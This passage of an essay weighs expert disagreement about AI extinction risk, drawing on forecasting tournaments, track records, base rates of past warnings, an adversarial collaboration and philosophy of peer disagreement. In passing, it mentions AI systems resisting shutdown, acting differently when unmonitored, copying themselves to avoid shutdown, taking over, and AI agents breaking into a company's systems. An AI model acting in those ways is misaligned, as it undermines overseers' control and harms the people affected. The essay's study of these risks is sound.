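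Holden Karnofsky thought it would be a mistake to wait for a mature field before acting, because one might not form in time. He also argued that an idea attracts serious critics only once people start to take it seriously. Open Philanthropy, the foundation he helped to run, had produced many of the reports behind his forecast and asked outside specialists to review them. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critique by participants in a training programme, judged that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the reports. Karnofsky became more confident when none of the reviewers found a fatal flaw. But if he was right that no field existed, the lack of a fatal flaw was weaker evidence than it sounds. An economist could check the economics and a neuroscientist the comparison with brains, but no reviewer was an established expert on the whole argument.

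His description of the field is partly out of date. Organisations such as Epoch AI and METR now track what AI systems can do, and the British and American governments have bodies that test them. But in a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma and colleagues still call AI forecasting immature, mainly because too few forecasts can yet be checked for accuracy. They also note that people with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about the risk. Language models wrote most of the RAND report's first draft, which human researchers directed and checked. There are now many more specialists than in 2021, but nobody has shown that they are experts in Goldman's stronger sense. Most of them also study what AI can do and when, which is only the first of the four questions.

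### If nobody is an expert, should people ignore the pessimists?

The forecasts are weak, but this does not show that the danger is small. Some critics still conclude from the weak forecasts that people can disregard the warnings. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "we ought to dismiss long-range forecasts with low confidence scores" and that focusing on existential risk distracts from harms AI is already causing.

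If nobody is an expert on AI catastrophe, the optimists have no special authority either. LeCun claims that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity, but according to Narayanan and Kapoor, only the asteroid probability has a sound basis. A reader who refuses to accept Hinton's 10% on trust should treat LeCun's much lower figure the same way.

A reader who ignores every expert should keep the credence she had before hearing from them, whether that was 5% or 30%. The lack of proven experts is not evidence of safety, because an unprecedented event would have none whether or not it was likely. To justify a very low credence, she needs a positive reason to expect safety, such as evidence that developers would notice and correct dangerous behaviour long before it became uncontrollable. That claim needs as much support as the pessimists' claims do.

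Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone would believe two people who gave an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Nobody would, but most people already have good reasons to think a landing very unlikely, since astronomers have searched for decades without finding any sign of aliens. AI is different because large companies are openly trying to build the systems in question. The comparison with aliens shows that a number without reasons has no authority, but not what someone should believe after setting the number aside.

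The failure of all earlier predictions of the end of the world gives sceptics only weak evidence against warnings about AI. Using it as evidence means treating religious prophecies, fears of overpopulation and warnings about AI as one reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of comparison when pessimists make it. Any list of past predictions of human extinction would also contain only false ones, because nobody would be left to compile the list after a true one.

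Ignorance does not support the pessimists either. Giving catastrophe a 50% chance because it will either happen or not is arbitrary, since the same reasoning gives 10% if the future is divided into ten possible outcomes and catastrophe is one of them. Near-certainty of catastrophe is even harder to defend, because it requires confidence about several questions on which nobody has shown much skill.

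The best argument for giving the pessimists less influence is political. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and a person could agree with that at almost any estimate of the risk. Others would say that AI companies are the ones imposing a risk on everybody else and should have to show that their products are safe, as drug manufacturers do. Which position a reader prefers will depend on her politics as well as her view of the evidence. But Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That is a prediction about the same unprecedented outcome, so it needs evidence too, even without a number attached.

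## Can track records show which dissenters to believe?

Nobody can have a record of forecasting human extinction, but people who give opinions on it have usually made other predictions, and some of those have turned out right or wrong. A dissenter who was right about AI five years ago seems to deserve more trust than one who was wrong. How much more depends on what the earlier predictions were about and who chose which ones to count.

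### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest study so far of how forecasting skill relates to opinions about extinction. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change or existential risk in general. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that both groups could claim to know something about humanity's future, the specialists because they knew the subjects and the superforecasters because they had been accurate over short periods.

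Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams of their own kind, then in mixed teams. In the last stage they read another team's forecasts and reasons. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how the organisers rewarded people both for accuracy and for giving reasons that made others' forecasts more accurate. They could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so on distant questions they rewarded participants for predicting the others' answers.

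Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did not converge on good estimates as hoped, even with money at stake. At the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000) by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%, about eight times as much. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1% and 6%. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap, and the Forecasting Research Institute later ran a smaller project to find out why the groups disagreed.

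The superforecasters had better track records, but the experts knew more about AI, so it is hard to decide which group to believe. The short-run questions offered a way to compare them.

### What had the forecasters got right by 2025?

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that both groups had expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did, and that the superforecasters were further off. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

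| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

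The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Together, the four results may be little more evidence than one of them, because language models generally improved faster than expected, and anyone who underrated that progress was likely to miss all four. If the results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour.

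The experts may also have done better for a reason unrelated to their knowledge of AI. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and in AI that expectation happened to be right. Specialists in climate technology also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but their forecasts were further from the actual results. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

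Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the third percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue.

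The Institute also tested whether the more accurate participants had different views about extinction, and found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero. Neither sceptics nor worried experts can therefore cite the tournament as evidence that better forecasters share their view. Skill could still be related to these estimates. The groups were about equally accurate and 38 questions measure skill only roughly, so the test could easily have missed a real connection.

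The errors about AI progress still matter because estimates of risk can depend on how fast AI advances. The Institute's standing panel put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. A superforecaster whose low estimate depended on slow progress now has a reason to raise it, though one who thought that even very capable AI would be easy to control has much less reason to do so.

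The standing panel should eventually provide a longer record, but in 2025 the Institute still listed a panel of this kind among its coming projects. The panel's forecasts can therefore be checked against little more than a year of events, which can show at most how well its members predict about a year ahead.

The tournament's next large batch of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* popularised worries about AI, will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to one if he doesn't.

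### Does skill over three years carry over to eighty?

A forecaster who always predicts that nothing will change does well over three years, because most things change little in that time. She would also predict every year that humanity will survive, and she would be right until the year it went extinct. The Institute gives a similar explanation for the success of its simple rules, noting that many of the resolved questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Success at predicting continuity is little help in judging whether AI will end in catastrophe, which is largely a question of whether something unprecedented will happen.

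Humanity's survival since 2022 also provides almost no direct evidence about which group's estimate of extinction risk is better. If the risk were spread evenly up to 2100, a total risk of 3% would amount to about 0.12% in the first three years, and a total risk of 0.38% to about 0.015%, so both groups would have been nearly certain that humanity would survive those years. On the same assumption, even someone who gave extinction a 90% chance by 2100 would have put the chance of surviving the first three years at about 92%. Most pessimists expect the danger to come later, from systems that nobody has built yet, so survival so far is even less surprising to them.

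Forecasters also become less accurate the further ahead they predict. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters and who helped run this one, had earlier studied political forecasts by several hundred experts. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner write that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. Superforecasters do better than that over months, but nobody has been able to test them over decades, and they get no feedback that would help them learn to forecast that far ahead.

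Some forecasting skill may carry over, since people who avoid overconfidence on small questions may also avoid it on large ones. A good record on one part of the problem is also evidence of judgement about that part. Someone who correctly predicted how fast AI would learn mathematics has shown some judgement about what AI systems will be able to do, but not about whether people can control those systems' aims or how governments would respond if people could not.

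### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

Most dissenters have never entered a tournament, so assessing their records means searching their writing. In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was virtually certain to die from AI and could only hope to "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, replied in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Many newcomers to the subject were giving Yudkowsky's estimate special weight because he had helped found the field and had probably thought about AI risk longer than anyone else. Garfinkel argued that they should trust it no more than the estimate of any other intelligent person who has spent a lot of time on the subject.

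His clearest examples are old. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected transformative nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) by 2010 and thought it would lead to extinction by default. In 2001, he thought his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

Garfinkel's third example comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small group of programmers discovering a few deep insights and using modest computers to write an AI that would improve its own code and rapidly transform the world. Hanson emphasized computing power more, along with the knowledge a system would need to contain. Progress since then has required enormous amounts of computing power and data, which Garfinkel thinks fits Hanson's side better. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project to type common-sense knowledge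 into a computer by hand, which Garfinkel calls a dead end.

Two further examples concern arguments rather than predictions. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, when the published arguments, in Garfinkel's view, still had large gaps. Yudkowsky later relied on "coherence arguments", which use theorems about rational choice to infer how advanced AI would behave. Several researchers think these arguments prove much less than he took them to. Finally, Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

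#### Are the examples a fair sample?

Defenders of Yudkowsky objected that he was barely an adult when he made the first two predictions, that he had called the AI date a guess, and that he had long ago disowned everything he wrote before 2002. Some also still agree with him about the 2008 debate and the later arguments. In their view, Garfinkel had listed two youthful mistakes and several current disagreements, and a critic could make a similar list for anyone who had written as much.

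Garfinkel himself had called the examples "cherry-picked." In later reflections on the post, he explained that he had read many old documents from the field and used the examples that came to mind first. He conceded that he had not properly defended his conclusion about deference and said he might drop the example about coherence arguments. But he still thought the nanotechnology prediction was informative because it so closely resembled the current one. In both cases, Yudkowsky was far more confident than others that a new technology would soon kill everyone.

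How Garfinkel found his examples matters for the same reason as the journalist's search for an alarmed expert. If a prolific author has made 40 bold predictions and 30 were reasonable, a critic can still fill a post with the other ten. A list of failures is therefore nearly as likely for a good forecaster as for a bad one, so it should not change a reader's opinion much.

The nanotechnology example is harder to dismiss in this way. Yudkowsky founded an institute and organised years of work around his beliefs about near-future technology. A person has only a few beliefs of that importance, so Garfinkel had few to choose from. Garfinkel at first wanted to argue that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, but decided he could not defend this without a more thorough review. Nobody seems to have done that review, which would be more useful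 than either side's examples.

One commenter defended Yudkowsky on different grounds, arguing that people who open up a new subject make bold claims, some of which will be wrong, whereas cautious researchers have clean records largely because they risked little. He recommended correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still deferring to the direction of his views more than to almost anyone else's. Garfinkel replied that having important new ideas and giving reliable probabilities are different abilities. He accepted that pioneers deserve some extra weight, other things being equal, but added that a person can also be early because he is too confident and runs ahead of the evidence.

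Garfinkel's distinction seems right, and it matches the difference between raising a neglected question and holding a minority opinion about the answer. Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI could be dangerous when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and many leading researchers now agree that it deserves attention. That success is a good reason to read his arguments, but it is much weaker evidence that the chance of catastrophe is 95% rather than 10%, since most of the researchers who came to share his concern did not adopt his estimate.

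#### A prediction that came true

Yudkowsky has also made predictions that turned out well. In late 2021, he and Paul Christiano, who is much less pessimistic, disagreed about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives Christiano's probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold, and Christiano conceded.

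Christiano had worked out beforehand how much this should count. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so a reader who had trusted the two men equally could now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about a tenth, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%. But Christiano thought a smaller change would also be reasonable, because neither man had thought carefully about the question and he had never worked in the field. The disagreement also did not test their main differences about AI.

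Yudkowsky's 16% looks even better next to the superforecasters' 2.3% in the tournament, since he gave the gold medal about seven times the probability they did. But he too thought it would probably not happen. The medal may also have been less of a milestone than it seemed. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI systems could already solve.

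A track record requires more than one correct forecast. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) sets out four conditions. The forecasts must be recorded in advance, clear enough for people to agree on whether they came true, stated as probabilities, and numerous enough to rule out luck and selection. The olympiad forecast meets the first three conditions but not the fourth, and Garfinkel's examples meet hardly any. By this standard, most prominent people in the debate, pessimists and optimists alike, have no track record.

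Bad predictions by other famous experts are just as easy to find. In January 2022, LeCun said on a podcast that a model trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within little more than a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. In 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and hire radiologists. LeCun underestimated AI and Hinton overestimated it, but both examples are as cherry-picked as Garfinkel's. They mainly show that even great scientists can be confidently wrong about what AI will do next.

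### How often do warnings about technology prove right?

When individual records are this thin, a reader might look at how similar warnings have turned out. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University examined 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 about health dangers from technology, including fluoridated water, the pesticide DDT, nuclear weapons tests and birth control pills. He took the cases from Edward Lawless's 1977 collection and judged them with 30 to 50 years of hindsight. A review in *Resources* of his book, *True Warnings and False Alarms*, reports that 18 of the 31 warnings (58%) were valid.

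Mazur then looked for signs that could have distinguished true warnings from false ones at the time. Warnings that reached the press as reports of ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizens' groups. Warnings were less likely to be true if they appeared when the news was already full of other health scares. Heavily promoted warnings were as likely to be true as those that received routine coverage.

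By these signs, the best-known warnings about AI catastrophe do not look especially reliable. Coxon published his in a social media post, and Yudkowsky and Soares published theirs in a book meant to win support for a ban. The warnings also come when the news is full of alarming stories about AI. But Mazur's patterns come from only 31 cases, so some may have arisen by chance. Rachel Carson, who made DDT a public issue with *Silent Spring*, is also an important exception to them. She was not working as a research scientist, and she wrote when other chemical scares were fresh in people's minds.

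#### The 88 alleged false alarms

Critics of regulation often say that governments overreact to dangers that turn out to be imaginary. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had described as an overreaction. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, but most of the cases came from a few books. One was Mazur's, so the two studies overlap.

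Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected danger and later evidence justified at least "high confidence", meaning a probability of 67% or more, that the danger did not exist. Only four of the 88 cases qualified: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and measures against saccharin, food irradiation and a fungal disease of maize called Southern corn leaf blight. About a third of the cases, including acid rain, turned out to be real dangers. In another third, such as the effects of long-term mobile phone use, Hansen and Tickner thought the evidence did not yet support a conclusion.

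Most of the remaining cases did not qualify for reasons that have little to do with whether the warning was true. For example, the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was false, but Hansen and Tickner classed it as an "unregulated alarm" because no regulator restricted the vaccine. In other cases, the activity posed a different danger from the one critics had discussed, or the regulation reduced one risk but increased another.

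These choices of definition have a large effect on the result. If about 29 of the 88 cases were real dangers and four were false alarms, then false alarms made up only 12% of the settled cases. About 26 cases fall into the remaining categories. Counting all of them as false alarms too would raise the share to about half, which is an upper limit because some of them involved real dangers.

The sample is also a problem because all 88 cases are ones that critics had already called false alarms. It leaves out warnings that everyone accepts were right, such as those about asbestos, and scares that faded before anyone wrote about them. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings that proved correct, but they cannot measure this ratio from a list of alleged false alarms alone. The study does support checking any claim that a past warning was a false alarm,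 because such claims are often wrong or premature.

### One dissent that succeeded and one that failed

In the early 1980s most doctors attributed stomach and duodenal ulcers to excess acid, often made worse by stress. Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, had noticed curved bacteria in stomach samples. He and Barry Marshall, a trainee physician, proposed that the bacteria were responsible. In 1984 they reported in *The Lancet* that, of the 100 patients they had examined, all 13 with duodenal ulcers had the bacteria. Marshall then drank a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer.

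Other doctors had reason to hesitate, because the bacteria might have been growing in stomachs that were already damaged. Marshall, Warren and their colleagues answered this in 1988 with a trial of drugs that killed the bacteria. Over the following year, ulcers came back in 21% of the patients who were free of the bacteria and 84% of those who still had them. In 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients, and in 2005 Marshall and Warren received the Nobel Prize.

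Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, started with much better credentials than Marshall. He had helped identify the first known cancer gene in a virus, and he belonged to the US National Academy of Sciences. From 1987 he argued that HIV was harmless, and he came to blame AIDS on recreational drugs and the early AIDS medicine AZT.

Researchers could test this as well. Many British people with haemophilia had caught HIV from contaminated blood products, but others had not. In 1995, Sarah Darby and her colleagues reported in *Nature* that among people with severe haemophilia, the yearly death rate had stayed at 8 per 1,000 in those without HIV but had risen to 81 per 1,000 in those with it. Drug use could not explain that difference, and in a study of men in San Francisco, only those with HIV developed AIDS, whatever drugs they took.

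Duesberg did not change his mind. In 2000 he joined an advisory panel set up by the South African president Thabo Mbeki, whose government delayed the use of HIV drugs. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that the delay had caused more than 330,000 deaths.

Anyone who chose between these dissenters by their credentials at the start would have chosen wrongly. Neither their confidence nor the size of the opposition would have helped, because all three men were sure they were right and most specialists rejected both ideas. The difference became clear when other researchers tested each idea's predictions about people with and without the infection.

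The claim that AI will cause human extinction cannot be tested directly, but parts of the argument for it can. Researchers can check whether AI systems resist being switched off, whether they behave differently when their inputs suggest nobody is monitoring them, and whether training removes such behaviour or only hides it. A dissenter who says in advance which results would lower her confidence, and then lowers it when they arrive, deserves more trust than one who explains every result away. The same applies to an optimist who expects engineers to fix each problem as it appears.

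### The dissenters people remember

People who defend an unpopular idea often point out that Galileo, or Marshall and Warren, were once rejected too. That is true, but generalizing from these examples is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that are still visible. Dissenters who were right end up in textbooks, while most of those who were wrong are forgotten.

Suppose that over a century, 1,000 scientists reject their field's main view and 20 of them are right. If people remember 15 of those 20 but only 10 of the 980 who were wrong, then 60% of the remembered dissenters were right, compared with 2% of all dissenters. Someone who has read only about the remembered dissenters will greatly overestimate the next dissenter's chances of being right.

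Memory distorts the record of warnings in a similar way. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets argued against launching *Challenger* in cold weather, and the shuttle broke apart after launch. Their warning is famous because the disaster happened. Warnings before launches that went well are much harder to find, so a collection of famous warnings will include a larger share of correct ones than warnings in general.

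Collections of past warnings can also lean the other way. The critics whose books supplied most of Hansen and Tickner's cases were looking for false alarms. The European Environment Agency's previous volume on the subject, from 2001, contained only warnings that governments had wrongly ignored. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions but received none they considered suitable. These two sources would lead readers to opposite conclusions about whether most warnings are true.

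Readers therefore can't apply a single base rate of true warnings to AI. In Mazur's sample of health controversies, 58% of the warnings were valid. A list of past predictions of human extinction can contain only false ones, because nobody would be alive to record a true one. Among scientists who reject their field's main view, the proportion who are right is probably low, though nobody has a full list. Warnings about AI catastrophe belong to some extent in each of these groups.

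Even the 58% would be weak evidence about extinction, because a warning can be valid without its worst version being true. Mazur counted a warning as valid if the threat to health was real, whether it harmed dozens of people or millions. By that standard, warnings about AI have already proved valid, since AI agents broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026, but Yudkowsky's claim that everyone will die could still be wrong.

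## Why do experts still disagree after hearing each other's reasons, and how far should that move a belief?

Few experts have track records that show which of them to believe, so it would help if they could resolve their disagreements by debating them. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute gave 22 people eight weeks to try. By the end, each side could explain the other's arguments well, but their typical estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150. Philosophers disagree about whether people in that position should move their estimates closer together or leave them unchanged.

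### Eleven concerned forecasters and eleven sceptics

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and try to say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited two groups of eleven for one such study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction through AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned group. The organisers chose the groups to be equal in size and opposed in opinion, so the even split doesn't show how experts divide in general.

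The sceptics read essays by Karnofsky and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They typically spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned participants. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a participant's mind on the main issue.

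The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this more narrowly than most surveys do, as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. A future in which machines permanently control billions of people would not count. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to the focus on extinction, saying it was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

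At the start, the median concerned participant gave catastrophe a 25% chance and the median sceptic 0.10%. Eight weeks later the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Little of even this small change came from persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments and the public had responded to AI since the release of GPT-4 that spring. Another had come to think it more likely that AI would take over without killing everyone. Only one gave a reason that sounds like a sceptic's, a better understanding of how often other species have died out since humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

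Misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments for both sides, and each group's account of the other's arguments closely matched what that group had written. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought it very hard to kill everyone and distrusted theories without real examples. The sceptics knew that the concerned group saw no reliable way to control advanced AI and expected competition to make developers careless. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and one concerned participant used the same form of argument in reply, saying that many things would have to go right for it to survive.

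People can summarise an argument without seeing why others find it convincing, and a few participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. But these eleven sceptics had spent two working weeks on the subject, so Field's suggestion that scepticism comes from unfamiliarity cannot explain theirs.

### Which events by 2030 would change their minds?

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030, and made forecasts on the few dozen most promising. They estimated how likely each event was, and how likely catastrophe would be if the event happened. A useful crux has to be reasonably likely as well as important, because an event that would change everyone's mind is little help if it will almost certainly not occur.

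The best shared crux was about METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. If the group reached that conclusion, the median sceptic's estimated chance of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to just under 23%.

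Rosenberg and colleagues worked through the effect on a typical pair, given the pseudonyms Yael and Blake. Yael, who was concerned, put the probability of catastrophe at 22.9%, and Blake, a sceptic, put it at 0.2%. If METR reported such abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change, so they would disagree more. If METR did not, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4%. Both thought a negative result more likely, so the expected gap between them shrinks from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. The best available evidence would therefore probably bring them slightly closer, mainly because a negative result would reassure Yael.

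Part of the reason is mathematical. A person's present credence has to equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently think it more than 10% likely that she will end up above 1%, because that possibility alone would put her present credence above 0.1%. A sceptic therefore cannot consistently expect the answer to any question to raise her credence by much. The organisers also accept that they may have missed better questions. They did not ask how participants would react if several surprising things happened together, which might move people much further.

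Some predictions could come true without reducing the disagreement. The concerned group's median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was 43%, and the sceptics' was 2%. Every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. But when asked what such growth would mean, ten of the 22 said it would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign that AI had become dangerously powerful, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

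The groups also differed over whose change of mind would matter. If at least three of five named safety researchers, including Christiano and Soares, halved their own estimates by 2030, the median estimate among concerned participants would drop to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their estimates. The sceptics would learn most if superforecasters changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues write that the two groups largely do not trust each other's analyses, and what philosophers would advise them to do depends heavily on that trust.

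### How close are they on the next thousand years?

The sceptics also expected AI to become very capable. Their median chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 was 90%, compared with 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humanity as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics said that some important tasks would still need people, that machines would be slower to master the physical world, and that societies might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

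At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a broader set of harms caused by AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| Median probability | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (final estimate) | 20% | 0.12% |
| Any of the severe harms before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
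| Any of them between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Any of them between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any of them within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The rows for separate periods do not add up to the last row because each figure is the median of a different set of answers.

The table suggests that the two sides disagree more about extreme harms than about timing. The concerned median is about 170 times the sceptical one for existential catastrophe by 2100, but less than five times as high for the broader set of harms over the same period. Extending the period for the broader set to 1,000 years reduces the ratio to 1.3. Most of the narrowing therefore comes from adding less extreme harms. The groups remain far apart on whether AI will deliberately wipe out humanity this century, which the concerned group puts at 12% and the sceptical group at 0.02%.

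The sceptics' 30% also covers centuries about which nobody knows much, so it may reflect ignorance more than a considered fear of AI. Even so, their 0.12% does not mean they think AI is safe. One of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Is the dispute about facts or values?

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of such disputes in interviews from Lex Fridman's technology podcast from 2018 to March 2026. They used language models to break each guest's arguments about AI into premises, which they sorted into claims about present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one, more than 9,000 pairs in all, to find the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences.

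On average, 40% of the root disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. One of the pairs was LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

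The 9,000 pairs come from only 193 arguments, so they provide much less evidence than 9,000 independent pairs would, and one podcast's guests are not a random sample of experts. Speakers also tend to leave their values unstated, so the language models had to infer more than two-fifths of the premises about values and may have missed others. But the same method attributed about a third of disagreements over AI companions to values, so it can detect disputes of this kind.

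Koçak and colleagues say the adversarial collaboration supports their result. The support is weak, because the organisers asked participants for the probability of an event, which left little room for disagreements about what is good. Participants did differ in their general outlook. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

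The dispute is mainly about how the world works, rather than about values, where there might be no correct answer for the two sides to move towards. At least one group must therefore have badly misjudged the strength of the evidence or started from poor assumptions, so it makes sense to ask whether Yael should treat Blake's opinion as a sign that she is the one who has gone wrong.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by Robert Aumann. He proved that two perfectly rational people who start with the same credences must end up with the same credence if each one's conclusion is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. Real people meet none of these conditions exactly. The condition that they start with the same credences fails most clearly here, because the two groups began with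 such different ideas about how fast the world changes. The theorem therefore does not show that Yael or Blake is irrational, and they need a theory that works for people with different starting points.

### Should they meet in the middle?

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they are equally well informed and equally likely to be right about it. According to the equal weight view, someone who finds that a peer disagrees should give the peer's opinion as much weight as her own. Adam Elga and David Christensen both defended versions of this view in 2007.

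Christensen imagines friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One works out that each person owes $43, and another gets $45. The two have been equally good at such sums in the past. He thinks each should regard the two answers as about equally likely, because before doing the sum they would have agreed that if their answers differed, either could have made the mistake. The person who got $43 cannot settle the matter by pointing to her own calculation, because that calculation is in doubt.

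Elga adds that favouring oneself would lead to absurd results. Suppose the friends disagree about a hundred bills and one of them concludes each time that she was probably right. She would end up believing she was much better at arithmetic than her friend, without ever having checked a bill.

If Yael and Blake regard each other as peers, the equal weight view implies that both should adopt the average of their estimates. A simple average is about 11.5%, though other ways of averaging give much lower figures. Hardly anyone in the study moved nearly that far.

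Christensen allows an exception for answers that are obviously wrong, which both sides might want to use. If the friend says each person owes $450, more than the whole bill, the others can dismiss the answer. Many concerned people find 0.12% just as absurd, as many sceptics do 20%. But the diners can check $450 against the total on the bill. Yael and Blake have no similar check, so a number that seems absurd may only be far from one's own.

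A well-known objection is that the equal weight view undermines itself. Many able philosophers reject the view, so its supporters should apparently give their critics' opinion equal weight and stop being confident in it. That would leave them with less reason to compromise in any disagreement.

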